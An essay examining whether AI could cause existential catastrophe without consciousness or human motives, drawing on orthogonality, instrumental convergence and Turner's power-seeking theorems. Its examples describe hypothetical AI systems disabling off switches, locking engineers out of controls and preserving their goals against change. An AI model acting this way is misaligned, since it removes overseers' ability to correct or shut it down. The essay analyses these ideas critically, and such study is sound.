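# Can AI Be an Existential Risk Without a Human-like Mind, and Must Any Pathway End in Extinction?

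## What the two claims say

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that building or using AI systems leads to human extinction or to a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as the loss of control over its future. The usual argument for taking this risk seriously is at least twenty years old. People who build AI systems, people who study them and people who think the subject distracts from nearer problems still disagree about it.

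Two claims meet in that dispute. One is that an AI system could cause an existential catastrophe without consciousness, malice or any other human trait. The other is that no known pathway guarantees extinction, and that not knowing the pathway does not show that every route ends in catastrophe. (A pathway is a sequence of events leading from the building or use of AI to a catastrophe.)

The claim about human traits concerns what a system must be like to be dangerous, while the claim about guarantees concerns how certain the worst outcome is, so the second does not rebut the first. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) defend versions of both in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Their central thesis is that catastrophic risk requires no consciousness, hostility or intention to harm, but they also insist that evidence of severe disruption falls short of evidence for extinction. In *Is Power-Seeking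 AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) rests an older case for concern on agents much more intelligent than people, with problematic objectives and incentives to seek power, none of which requires feelings.

### What "human-like" can mean

At least five different properties go by this name:

- consciousness, meaning that the system has experiences;
- emotions and motives such as anger, fear or resentment;
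- evolved drives, the urges towards survival and dominance that natural selection left in humans;
- a human way of thinking, reaching conclusions by the steps a person would take;
- outward behaviour, talking and acting as a person would.

A system can have one of these traits without the others. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) uses the example of a small program that solves calculus problems. It probably outperforms most people at this task, yet few would call it conscious. The program is harmless, but it illustrates that a system can do a task well without experiencing anything. A chess program is goal-directed, in that anyone can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it selects them in order to win, but it guards its king without fearing death. A wasp has evolved drives but, as far as anyone can tell, nothing like human reasoning. A chatbot can write a convincing letter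 of complaint whether or not it has ever felt annoyed.

Taken literally, "any other human trait" asks too much. A system able to take control away from humanity would presumably have to plan and use tools, and humans do those things too. The defensible reading is that none of the five properties is necessary. Sienicki and Sienicki treat autonomy in this spirit, as a fact about engineering and deployment: how far a system can select and carry out actions with little human intervention. (Whether talk of "goals" brings a human assumption back in is a fair question, and a harder one.)

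Consciousness causes the most confusion. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a debate that blurs together artificial general intelligence, superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and artificial consciousness. It treats all three as strongly related to fears of existential risk. That may accurately describe how people talk, but it does not show that the danger depends on consciousness. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, instead calls the question of sentience "completely irrelevant" to the potential danger.

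Calling consciousness "completely irrelevant" is too strong. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) describes how an AI's beliefs about consciousness could lead to catastrophe. An AI that believes it is conscious might conclude that it is a "utility monster", a being that gains so much more well-being from resources than anyone else that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should give it everything. By that reasoning, killing all humans could be morally correct. According to the paper, this would not even be misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

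Even if the pathway is real, it depends on a belief that could be false, and the paper gives the same role to companies that believe their AI is conscious. Consciousness, or a belief about it, might therefore raise the risk along one pathway without being necessary for risk in general. According to the same paper, the problems of alignment and dangerous human use would remain even if all AI were provably non-conscious.

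### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction is the death of every human being. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. An engineered disease would cause extinction only if it reached every community, including remote ones, and killed everyone in them.

Existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also futures in which people survive and permanently lose their prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the examples of permanent disempowerment and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

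Sienicki and Sienicki describe how disempowerment could happen without a disaster. Institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or more reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course, until humans keep their formal authority without effective influence. No one has to die for this to happen, and everyone may be healthy and prosperous throughout. It is an existential catastrophe if people have no realistic way to take the decisions back, and only dependence if they do.

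A global catastrophe is harm on a worldwide scale from which humanity could recover. For example, AI-run power and payment systems could fail, and millions of people could starve before governments rebuilt them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk more broadly, at the level of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and counts existential risk as a subset of it. The narrower definition is more useful for judging the two claims because it separates recoverable outcomes from unrecoverable ones, regardless of how many people die.

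Permanence is hard to establish. A society that has failed to recover by some date may yet recover later, and a low estimated chance of recovery is an estimate, not an irreversible collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki write the existential event as a union of three outcomes:

E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency

The terms stand for biological extinction, permanent loss of the capacity to sustain or rebuild a civilisation, and permanent loss of meaningful human influence. Since extinction is one member of the union, P(E) ≥ P(E_bio). Anyone's probability of existential catastrophe must therefore be at least as high as their probability of extinction, and it may be much higher. An argument that extinction is very improbable does not show that existential catastrophe is also improbable.

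In 2024 the research group AI Impacts published ten arguments for existential risk from AI, with objections to each, and one of the objections shows why this matters. The objection is that superior capability need not lead to extinction, since powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually gained independence. The survival of the weaker countries is relevant only to extinction, but their eventual independence bears on existential catastrophe because it suggests that domination can end. Whether domination by AI systems would end in the same way is a separate question.

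### Four strengths of claim

People also slide between statements of very different strength:

1. Some pathway from AI to existential catastrophe is possible.
2. Some such pathway is likely to happen.
3. One pathway guarantees extinction once it has begun.
4. Every pathway, once begun, ends in extinction.

Anything likely is also possible. If every pathway ends in extinction and there is at least one pathway, then some pathway guarantees extinction. If that pathway can begin, existential catastrophe is possible.

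There are no further implications. The claim that every pathway ends in extinction does not imply that extinction is likely, because it covers only what happens after a pathway begins, not how likely one is to begin. The conclusion that AI will kill everyone also requires the premise that some pathway is certain to begin.

Existential catastrophe can be likely even if no pathway guarantees extinction. If a pathway has a 90% chance of beginning and, once begun, a 90% chance of ending in existential catastrophe (the numbers are invented), the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With figures of 30% and 50%, the chance is 15%, which most people would still find alarming. So a critic who shows that no pathway guarantees extinction has refuted the claim that every pathway ends in extinction, but has not shown that existential catastrophe is impossible or unlikely.

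The claim about guarantees covers only known pathways, so an unknown one might still guarantee extinction. Not knowing of such a pathway does not show that all pathways end in extinction or that none do.

It is possible to reject the strong statements and still be worried, as Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, does in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects the notion that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but calls it "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". He thinks the case needs no specific story, only the observation that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability are a plausible and dangerous combination. This is an argument that misalignment is possible. Showing that it is likely would take more, and he does not claim to have done so.

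Some sceptics make the opposite mistake. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who are themselves worried about AI risk, report one such argument in their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*. It holds that AI becomes an existential risk only if a long series of if-then steps all come true, so a failure at any step prevents the catastrophe. But a failed step blocks only the pathway it belongs to, and a pathway whose steps merely might fail remains possible. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy give a weaker reply, that AI already does harm and that the danger compounds as machines grow more sophisticated. This supports the claim that AI is harmful, but the sceptics' argument was about existential catastrophe.

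"Likely" also needs a probability threshold, and people disagree about what it should be. AI Impacts reports that the median members of groups such as AI researchers and forecasters frequently put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI between 0.4% and 5%. People would not ordinarily call 5% likely, though it is high for an outcome this severe. The right threshold depends partly on the burden of proof, meaning who must supply evidence and what to do if it falls short.

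### Where opponents part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find where people's reasoning about AI risk diverges. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives, from its first episode in 2018 to episode 493 in March 2026. Two language models independently extracted each guest's arguments, and a third compared their output with the source material and made the final decision. The models laid out each argument as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion and classified every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement.

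The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic chains from different speakers and classified 82% of the pairs as having incompatible conclusions. Within those pairs, they searched for root disagreements, which are disagreements that do not depend on any other. The table compares each kind's share of root disagreements with the share expected if people disagreed about premises in proportion to how often they used them.

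| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% |

So the guests mostly disagree about what causes what and what will happen, and much less about what would be good. The small figure for definitions is somewhat uncertain, because guests across the whole set of interviews left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated and the models had to infer them.

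One pair in the study is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the survey on scepticism. LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concludes that permanent control of superintelligence resembles a perpetual motion machine, so nobody can guarantee lasting safety. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the historical record of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt. Yampolskiy's conclusion does not establish that extinction is certain, because even a proof that control must fail some day would leave open what happens afterwards.

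These figures come from one podcast whose guests are not a random sample, so the count of 106 against 87 should not be read as a poll of experts. Using models to extract the arguments adds uncertainty, because across all topics, 76% of the conclusions rest on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models supplied. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, but they did not check the sorting of disagreements behind the percentages. Koçak and colleagues also do not judge whether any premise is true or any argument sound.

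Their catalogue is still a good guide to what people argue, and two of its entries directly concern human-likeness. One is the "alien minds" argument, which is made up of five chains from four speakers. In this argument, a superintelligent AI need not be conscious, embodied or similar to human minds, so its thinking, goals or methods can be beyond human imagination. People then fail to recognise, predict or communicate with it, which allows it to dominate or harm them.

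The "no evolved drives" argument, which appears in six chains from five speakers, supports the opposite conclusion. Natural selection, not intelligence itself, gave humans their urge to dominate. People design AI instead of evolving it, so it has no inherent drive to preserve itself or dominate, and therefore no motive to threaten humanity.

Both arguments start from the observation that an AI system need not resemble a human being, but their conclusions require further assumptions. An unpredictable mind is dangerous only if it also has capability and some aim that conflicts with human interests. Removing evolved drives removes one source of motive, so the opposing conclusion, that AI is not dangerous, follows only if there is no other source.

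Many of the podcast's pessimists think there is another route to danger. Only four chains, from four speakers, involve a machine that turns hostile. In the largest pessimistic group, 14 chains from 12 speakers, a misaligned superintelligence adopts self-preservation and resource-gathering as subgoals of whatever else it pursues. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate aims are useful for very different final goals. If the claim is right, a system with no evolved urge to survive could still act to keep running, because it cannot finish its task once someone switches it off.

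## Restating the risk argument without human motives

If a system with no urge to survive can still act to keep running, we should be able to state the whole argument for AI risk without mentioning urges. We can check this by rewriting the argument without words such as "wants", "hates" or "rebels", describing only what the system computes and does, and seeing whether each step still follows from the one before.

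A mental word is often shorthand that can be replaced without changing the predictions. For example, "the chess program wants to win" can become "the program plays the move with the best estimated chance of winning". In other cases, the argument depends entirely on the mental word. Removing the resentment from "the AI will resent its controllers, so it will rebel" leaves only the claims that people control the AI and that it will act against them, with no reason why the first should lead to the second.

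People easily attribute human motives to nonhuman minds. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) repeats an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. Some old science-fiction magazine covers showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had given human tastes to a creature with an entirely different evolutionary history, probably without noticing.

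Warnings about AI can contain the same slip. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Omohundro (2009) predicts that a carelessly designed chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". That phrase fails the test, but his reasoning can be stated without comparing the robot to a human. A robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so if it ranks plans by how much chess they lead to, it will rank plans that end with it switched off low and choose others.

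### The argument, premise by premise

In these terms, the argument has four premises:

1. A system can find and carry out plans that change the world on a large scale, and people cannot reliably block them.
2. The objective by which the system ranks plans omits something people need.
3. The system selects its actions by how well they serve that objective.
4. The plan that ranks highest destroys what the objective omits, or removes people's ability to interfere.

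The conclusion is that the system does serious harm.

A system that runs fertiliser production across a continent might rank plans by tonnes produced. If one plan yielded 1,000,000 tonnes and left the rivers alone, and another yielded 1,000,001 tonnes and diverted all the drinking water, the system would rank the second plan higher. The harm would be a side effect, because the objective has no term for drinking water and no loss of it, however large, affects the ranking.

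If engineers would notice the diversion and close the valves, the second plan would yield much less than a million tonnes. A third plan, which diverts the water and locks the engineers out of the controls, would then rank highest. The engineers affect the ranking only because they would lower output, so no step requires hostility towards them.

Each premise can fail. A system that plans badly, or that people can easily stop, is no great danger whatever its objective. Almost every objective omits something, but the omission is harmless if the best plans never touch what is missing. The third premise is where the word "goal" comes in. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, treats an AI's goal as whatever it acts towards achieving, which requires no inner experience. (Some critics think that this picture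 of a rational agent is itself modelled on humans.)

The fourth premise does not follow from the other three. If the plan with the highest yield happened to leave the rivers alone, the first three premises would still be true, but nobody would go thirsty. The conclusion also covers only serious harm. For an existential catastrophe, the omitted thing would have to be essential to human survival or to human control of the future, and the plan would have to be extensive enough to destroy it permanently.

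Two well-known theses support the weaker parts of this argument. The orthogonality thesis is used to counter the hope that a sufficiently capable system would supply whatever its objective left out. Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why the best plan would so often involve removing people as obstacles.

### Capability does not supply the missing values

A system that could run a continent's industry would presumably know that people need water, but that knowledge might not change what it does. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, the system can predict that people will go thirsty, but the prediction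 affects how it ranks plans only if its objective gives thirst some weight.

In Bostrom's deliberately strange examples, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a particular island or to calculate the digits of pi for ever. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like these than one with human values. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system whose goal was to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

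The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They argue that a superintelligence would, by definition, also be far better than humans at ethical reasoning, so it would realize that killing everyone for a trivial goal is wrong and would change the goal.

Häggström replies with the example of an AI that maximises the number of paperclips and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It has not changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would almost always lead to fewer, so it keeps its original goal. The AI can follow every ethical argument that a human can, but following an argument does not by itself change how it ranks plans.

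This reply is less secure if there are objective moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them, and Häggström accepts that this leaves some questions unsettled. Bostrom answers that a system might plan superbly yet lack the faculty needed to grasp such truths fully. This treats intelligence rather narrowly, but the first premise of the risk argument requires only intelligence in that narrow sense.

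The orthogonality thesis is easy to overuse, however, because it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a task may be more likely to end up with the goal of doing that task than with some arbitrary goal. So orthogonality removes one source of reassurance, but an argument that real objectives will omit something vital has to rest on the difficulty of specifying or training the right ones.

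### Staying switched on as a means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, because each of these helps with almost any task. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they are present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

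Bostrom agrees with the underlying idea but thinks "drive" is a misleading word, because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He compares the tendencies to filing a tax return. Most people do it because not doing it causes trouble that interferes with nearly everything else, but nobody would say humans have a tax-return drive. In his version of instrumental convergence, he predicts that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims, because those aims are useful for so many final goals.

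Survival in this sense can be quite different from human survival. A program that can copy itself may not need the particular machine it runs on to survive, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. Bostrom therefore thinks keeping the same final goal is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. His argument applies only to goals that extend some way into the future, since survival would not otherwise help achieve them.

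The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the well-known example of a robot that is sent to fetch coffee and cannot do so if someone switches it off. Suppose the robot ranks plans only by the probability that the coffee arrives and, to use invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It could disable its off switch first, but the delay would add a 2% chance that the café closes before it arrives. Disabling the switch raises the probability of success from 90% to 98%, so the robot does it. The robot does not fear being switched off, and it has no reason to stay on after it delivers the coffee.

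If the chance that someone switches the robot off drops to 1%, going straight there succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 98% if it tampers with the switch first, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Gallow gives a similar example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this AI to improve its own mind or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the delivery.

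Gallow uses this to distinguish the claim that power or resources would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Bostrom's thesis conflates the two. Only the second predicts what a system will do, and it depends on what the system would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but most people do not try to become billionaires because they would rather not devote their lives to it.

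Gallow argues that a downside is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the downsides would be tiny for a superintelligence has already assumed something about its goals. That seems right for downsides such as delay, which matter for some goals and not for others. It is less convincing for the chance of failure, which should fall as capability rises. In Scientific American, Russell makes a related complaint about people who think we can simply switch such machines off, as if a superintelligent machine could not anticipate that.

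Philosophers also dispute the details of the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Even supporters accept exceptions. Häggström's paperclip maximiser would give up its goal if a more powerful AI offered it a mountain of paperclips for switching goals and threatened to destroy all its paperclips otherwise.

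### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether an AI's tendency to seek power would come from the structure of its situation, or whether people only imagine this tendency because they treat machines as human. They cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined an agent that turns the whole planet into computing resources to prove a mathematical conjecture. They also cite critics who regard this kind of worry as anthropomorphism.

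The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as any policy can. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

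Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, V*(s, γ) is the maximum discounted reward that any policy could collect starting from state s, and E is the average over the draws. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step.

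A small case is enough to see how the result works. A system can accept shutdown, which leads to a single end state, or stay on, which leads to a choice of three end states. Each end state lasts for ever, and the system maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the end state matters. Draw the values of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, and nothing distinguishes one draw from another, so each end state has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Staying on is optimal whenever the best end state is one of its three:

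P(staying on is optimal) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

With n end states to choose from, the probability is n/(n + 1), or 99% when n is 99. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The state with the three-way choice has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

Counting gives the same fraction without random draws. Four different values, say 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, and staying on is optimal in the other 18, or three-quarters. The theorem generalises this count to any initial rewards. For an agent that maximises average reward, at least half of the rearrangements of those rewards make it optimal to avoid a given end state, provided that the agent can reach another one. Shutdown is a state with no way out, so optimal policies tend to avoid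 it.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. They keep the ghosts and the movements but remove the score. Going left leads to a ghost and the "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of possible futures open. Not going left is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of these functions look nothing like the real score. The proof involves neither fear nor evolution, and they attribute the tendency to symmetries in the environment's structure.

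The result is sometimes harmless. Turner and colleagues also suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot fewer options.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The small case depends on several assumptions, including how patient the system is and how the model counts end states. If the system counted only the reward at the next step, it would compare the shutdown state with the single state it enters by staying on, and with identically distributed rewards, each would be equally likely to be the better option. The result would also change if shutdown could lead to three different end states, perhaps because the system could finish different jobs first. Each side would then have three end states, and staying on would be optimal in only half the cases.

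The argument's weakest point is its assumption that goals are random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify a good reward function rather than choosing one blindly. A designer who heavily rewarded shutdown on request could reverse the result, regardless of the number of rearrangements. But if the coffee robot got the maximum reward for being off whenever someone pressed the switch, its best plan might be to annoy people until someone pressed it. Turner and colleagues themselves suspect that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

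They also say that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite models. Even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and in most real tasks the system cannot observe the whole state of the world. They expect the main conclusions to generalise but have not proved it. They do not show that an agent with more power leaves other agents with less. They conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but admit that they do not formally understand when or why this would happen.

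Turner's later work removes some of these limits. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* assumes perfect optimisation, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to any decision procedure, provided it is "retargetable", roughly meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. This covers every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. If far more outcomes are available by gaining power than without it, most settings will lead the procedure to gain it.

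"Most settings" is a count of possible settings, not an estimate of which ones training produces. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the prediction to trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". That condition may well fail, because training uses reward to adjust a system's internal parameters, and the resulting system need not rank plans by that reward. The theorem therefore supports a statement about incentives, and whether a particular trained system responds to them is an empirical question.

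### More options is not the same as survival

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has random goals, and asks how much follows from this. He represents Sia's desires by a function that gives each possible world a number. The numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it.

His first result is that for any two one-off actions with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. So in the three-out-of-four case, staying on has the advantage only because Sia can choose among the three end states later. If staying on led to one of them by chance, Sia would compare one random value with an average of three, and would be equally likely to prefer either option.

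Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. When the values are normally distributed, the spread of the possible expected utilities of an action A is proportional to

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to world W. An action certain to lead to one world scores 1, and an action spread evenly over four worlds scores 1/2. A wider spread makes an action more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest: in one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses three actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

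Sia's second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she must choose between a and b, and will certainly choose a if she changes her desires first. If she keeps them, she can choose whichever of two worlds is better by her present standards, while changing them leads to just one world. If the values she now gives these three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three. This supports the item on Bostrom's list about preserving one's goals.

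The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later, and it follows from the same arithmetic as the shutdown case. But Gallow shows that this bias can lead an agent to risk its own death. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one complete plan starts with the safe option, while many start with roulette, such as playing once and stopping, or playing twice and stopping. If Sia's desires are random and she can commit to a plan, she is much more likely to play. Her desires give no special value to worlds in which she is alive, so the risk of death does little to deter her.

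Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. An outcome can be improbable even when there is a bias towards it. For example, a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. It is also unclear whether eliminating humans would keep more options open, since other agents can force an agent to make more decisions. Gallow concludes that the biases that do exist give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

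This objection is strong against any argument that starts from random goals and ends in probable catastrophe, but weaker against concern about the goals that people actually set. An AI company would have little use for a system with Sia's desires. It would want a system that earns money or finishes a research project, and a system can't do that work while it is switched off. Real goals may therefore give a system more reason to stay on than random ones do. But designers can also build in acceptance of shutdown, so dropping the assumption of randomness could move the estimate either way.

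Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also point out that an AI might desire power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare AI to states, as AI Impacts does in its objection about powerful countries, and add that a state may show restraint because it places some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

### Evolved drives and useful means

Critics often object to the risk argument on biological grounds. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who complains that disaster scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asks why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal itself comes from somewhere else.

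In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and Zador support the "no evolved drives" argument with examples from biology. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence was key to social dominance and so to reproductive success, and people came to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They argue that intelligence doesn't produce that drive any more than horns do. Orangutans are highly intelligent but largely solitary, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies. LeCun and Zador think that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They conclude that AI can serve whatever goals people give it.

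These critics therefore accept much of the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence does not determine goals, a clever machine need not be ambitious or kind. But they reject the claim that it would become ambitious anyway.

LeCun and Zador's argument works against the claim that a superintelligence would value domination for its own sake, as some humans do, but it does not rule out control as a means to another goal. They ask, "Why would a sentient AI want to take over the world?" Without "sentient" and "want", the question is whether taking control would help to achieve some goal that people have set. The evolutionary history of primates cannot settle that. The coffee robot did not evolve and its goal came from a customer, but with a 10% chance of interruption its best plan was still to disable the switch.

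Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, offers a more demanding version of the objection. He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are bundles of non-negotiable drives that hold in every context and belong to a coherent self, from those of programmed systems, which are narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no desire for self-preservation. If nobody asks a language model anything, he says, it will sit idle forever. He adds that many AI products are now loose collections of specialised models that run briefly and then stop, with no lasting entity whose survival could be at stake.

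The reply about means does not fully answer this. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation requires a goal about the future, and the shutdown theorem concerns agents that give weight to long-run outcomes. A system whose goal ends with its current answer gains little by staying on afterward. But Boudry's description fits a chatbot better than an AI agent that a company instructs to achieve some result and leaves running for weeks. Such an agent could treat an interruption as an obstacle without having a deep sense of self.

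Boudry accepts that natural selection among AI systems copying themselves in the wild could eventually produce real drives for self-preservation, though he thinks this would take millions of rounds. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents because of this risk. This route to danger differs from the argument from useful means because it would give machines something like animal drives, while that argument requires only a goal and a plan.

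Neither side has yet made its case. Pinker, LeCun and Boudry would have to show either that the systems people build will pursue only narrow, short-term goals or that developers can reliably make accepting correction part of a system's goal before they could conclude that AI will not seek control. LeCun and Zador cite Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being, but writing such a rule is much easier than training a system to follow it.

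Those who fear an AI takeover have to show that trained systems select actions for their distant outcomes, and that the benefits of gaining control outweigh the drawbacks and risks in the situations these systems will face. They also have to show that the incentive is strong enough, and the system capable enough, to cause extinction or a lasting loss of human control rather than only resistance to being switched off. None of these claims depends on whether the system feels anything. Researchers can test some of them by giving a system a task and a reason to expect that someone will switch it off before it finishes.

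## Looking for human assumptions that remain

The restated argument mentions no feelings, but its structure may still be modeled on a human. It assumes a system that keeps the same objective however clever it becomes, works as a single planner, and acts on its objective even when it can tell that people meant something else. Critics have challenged each of these assumptions, and some also think only a conscious machine could be dangerous in the way the argument describes.

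### Reconsidering a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is true of general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to ends. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

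The four-premise version of the argument avoids this charge because it relies on planning skill throughout. But Müller and Cannon doubt that planning skill alone could make a system dangerous. Their example is a chess program, which plays superbly but is harmless because it models only the game. To become a threat, it would have to take account of facts outside the game, such as its need for electricity. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

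A dangerous system would have to think like the general. Müller and Cannon find no principled reason why a Go-playing system that can recognize that it cannot win while switched off would stop short of asking whether anything matters more than Go. They add that a person brought up to count grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up.

Häggström extends his reply about the paperclip maximiser to this case. A system can consider a statement without accepting it, and intelligence makes some statements harder to accept, such as that the moon is green cheese. One of Müller and Cannon's examples is the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means Go games won, the statement is false, because killing all humans would leave the number of wins unchanged and so have zero utility. If it means the world's pleasure minus its suffering,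 the system can accept the statement without changing what it does.

So the line is less arbitrary than it looks, because the thought about the off switch changes which plan wins the most games, while the thought that some things matter more than Go does not.

This reply assumes that the goal stays fixed. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow view and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, maximising paperclips had never really been its goal. He concedes that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent system can have a stable final goal.

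A superintelligence with a bad goal would abandon it if three contested philosophical claims are all true: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and most of his reply fails if it holds. He is sceptical but thinks it deserves some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. To use invented numbers, if there is a 20% chance that the three claims are true and rule out catastrophe, and the risk is otherwise 10%, the overall risk is 0.8 × 10% = 8%.

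Even an AI that follows the true morality might not spare humanity. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, the AI would have reason to convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it.

The claim that moral knowledge leads to moral action is probably the weakest of the three. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% favoured internalism. A strong version of internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason or motive to do it.

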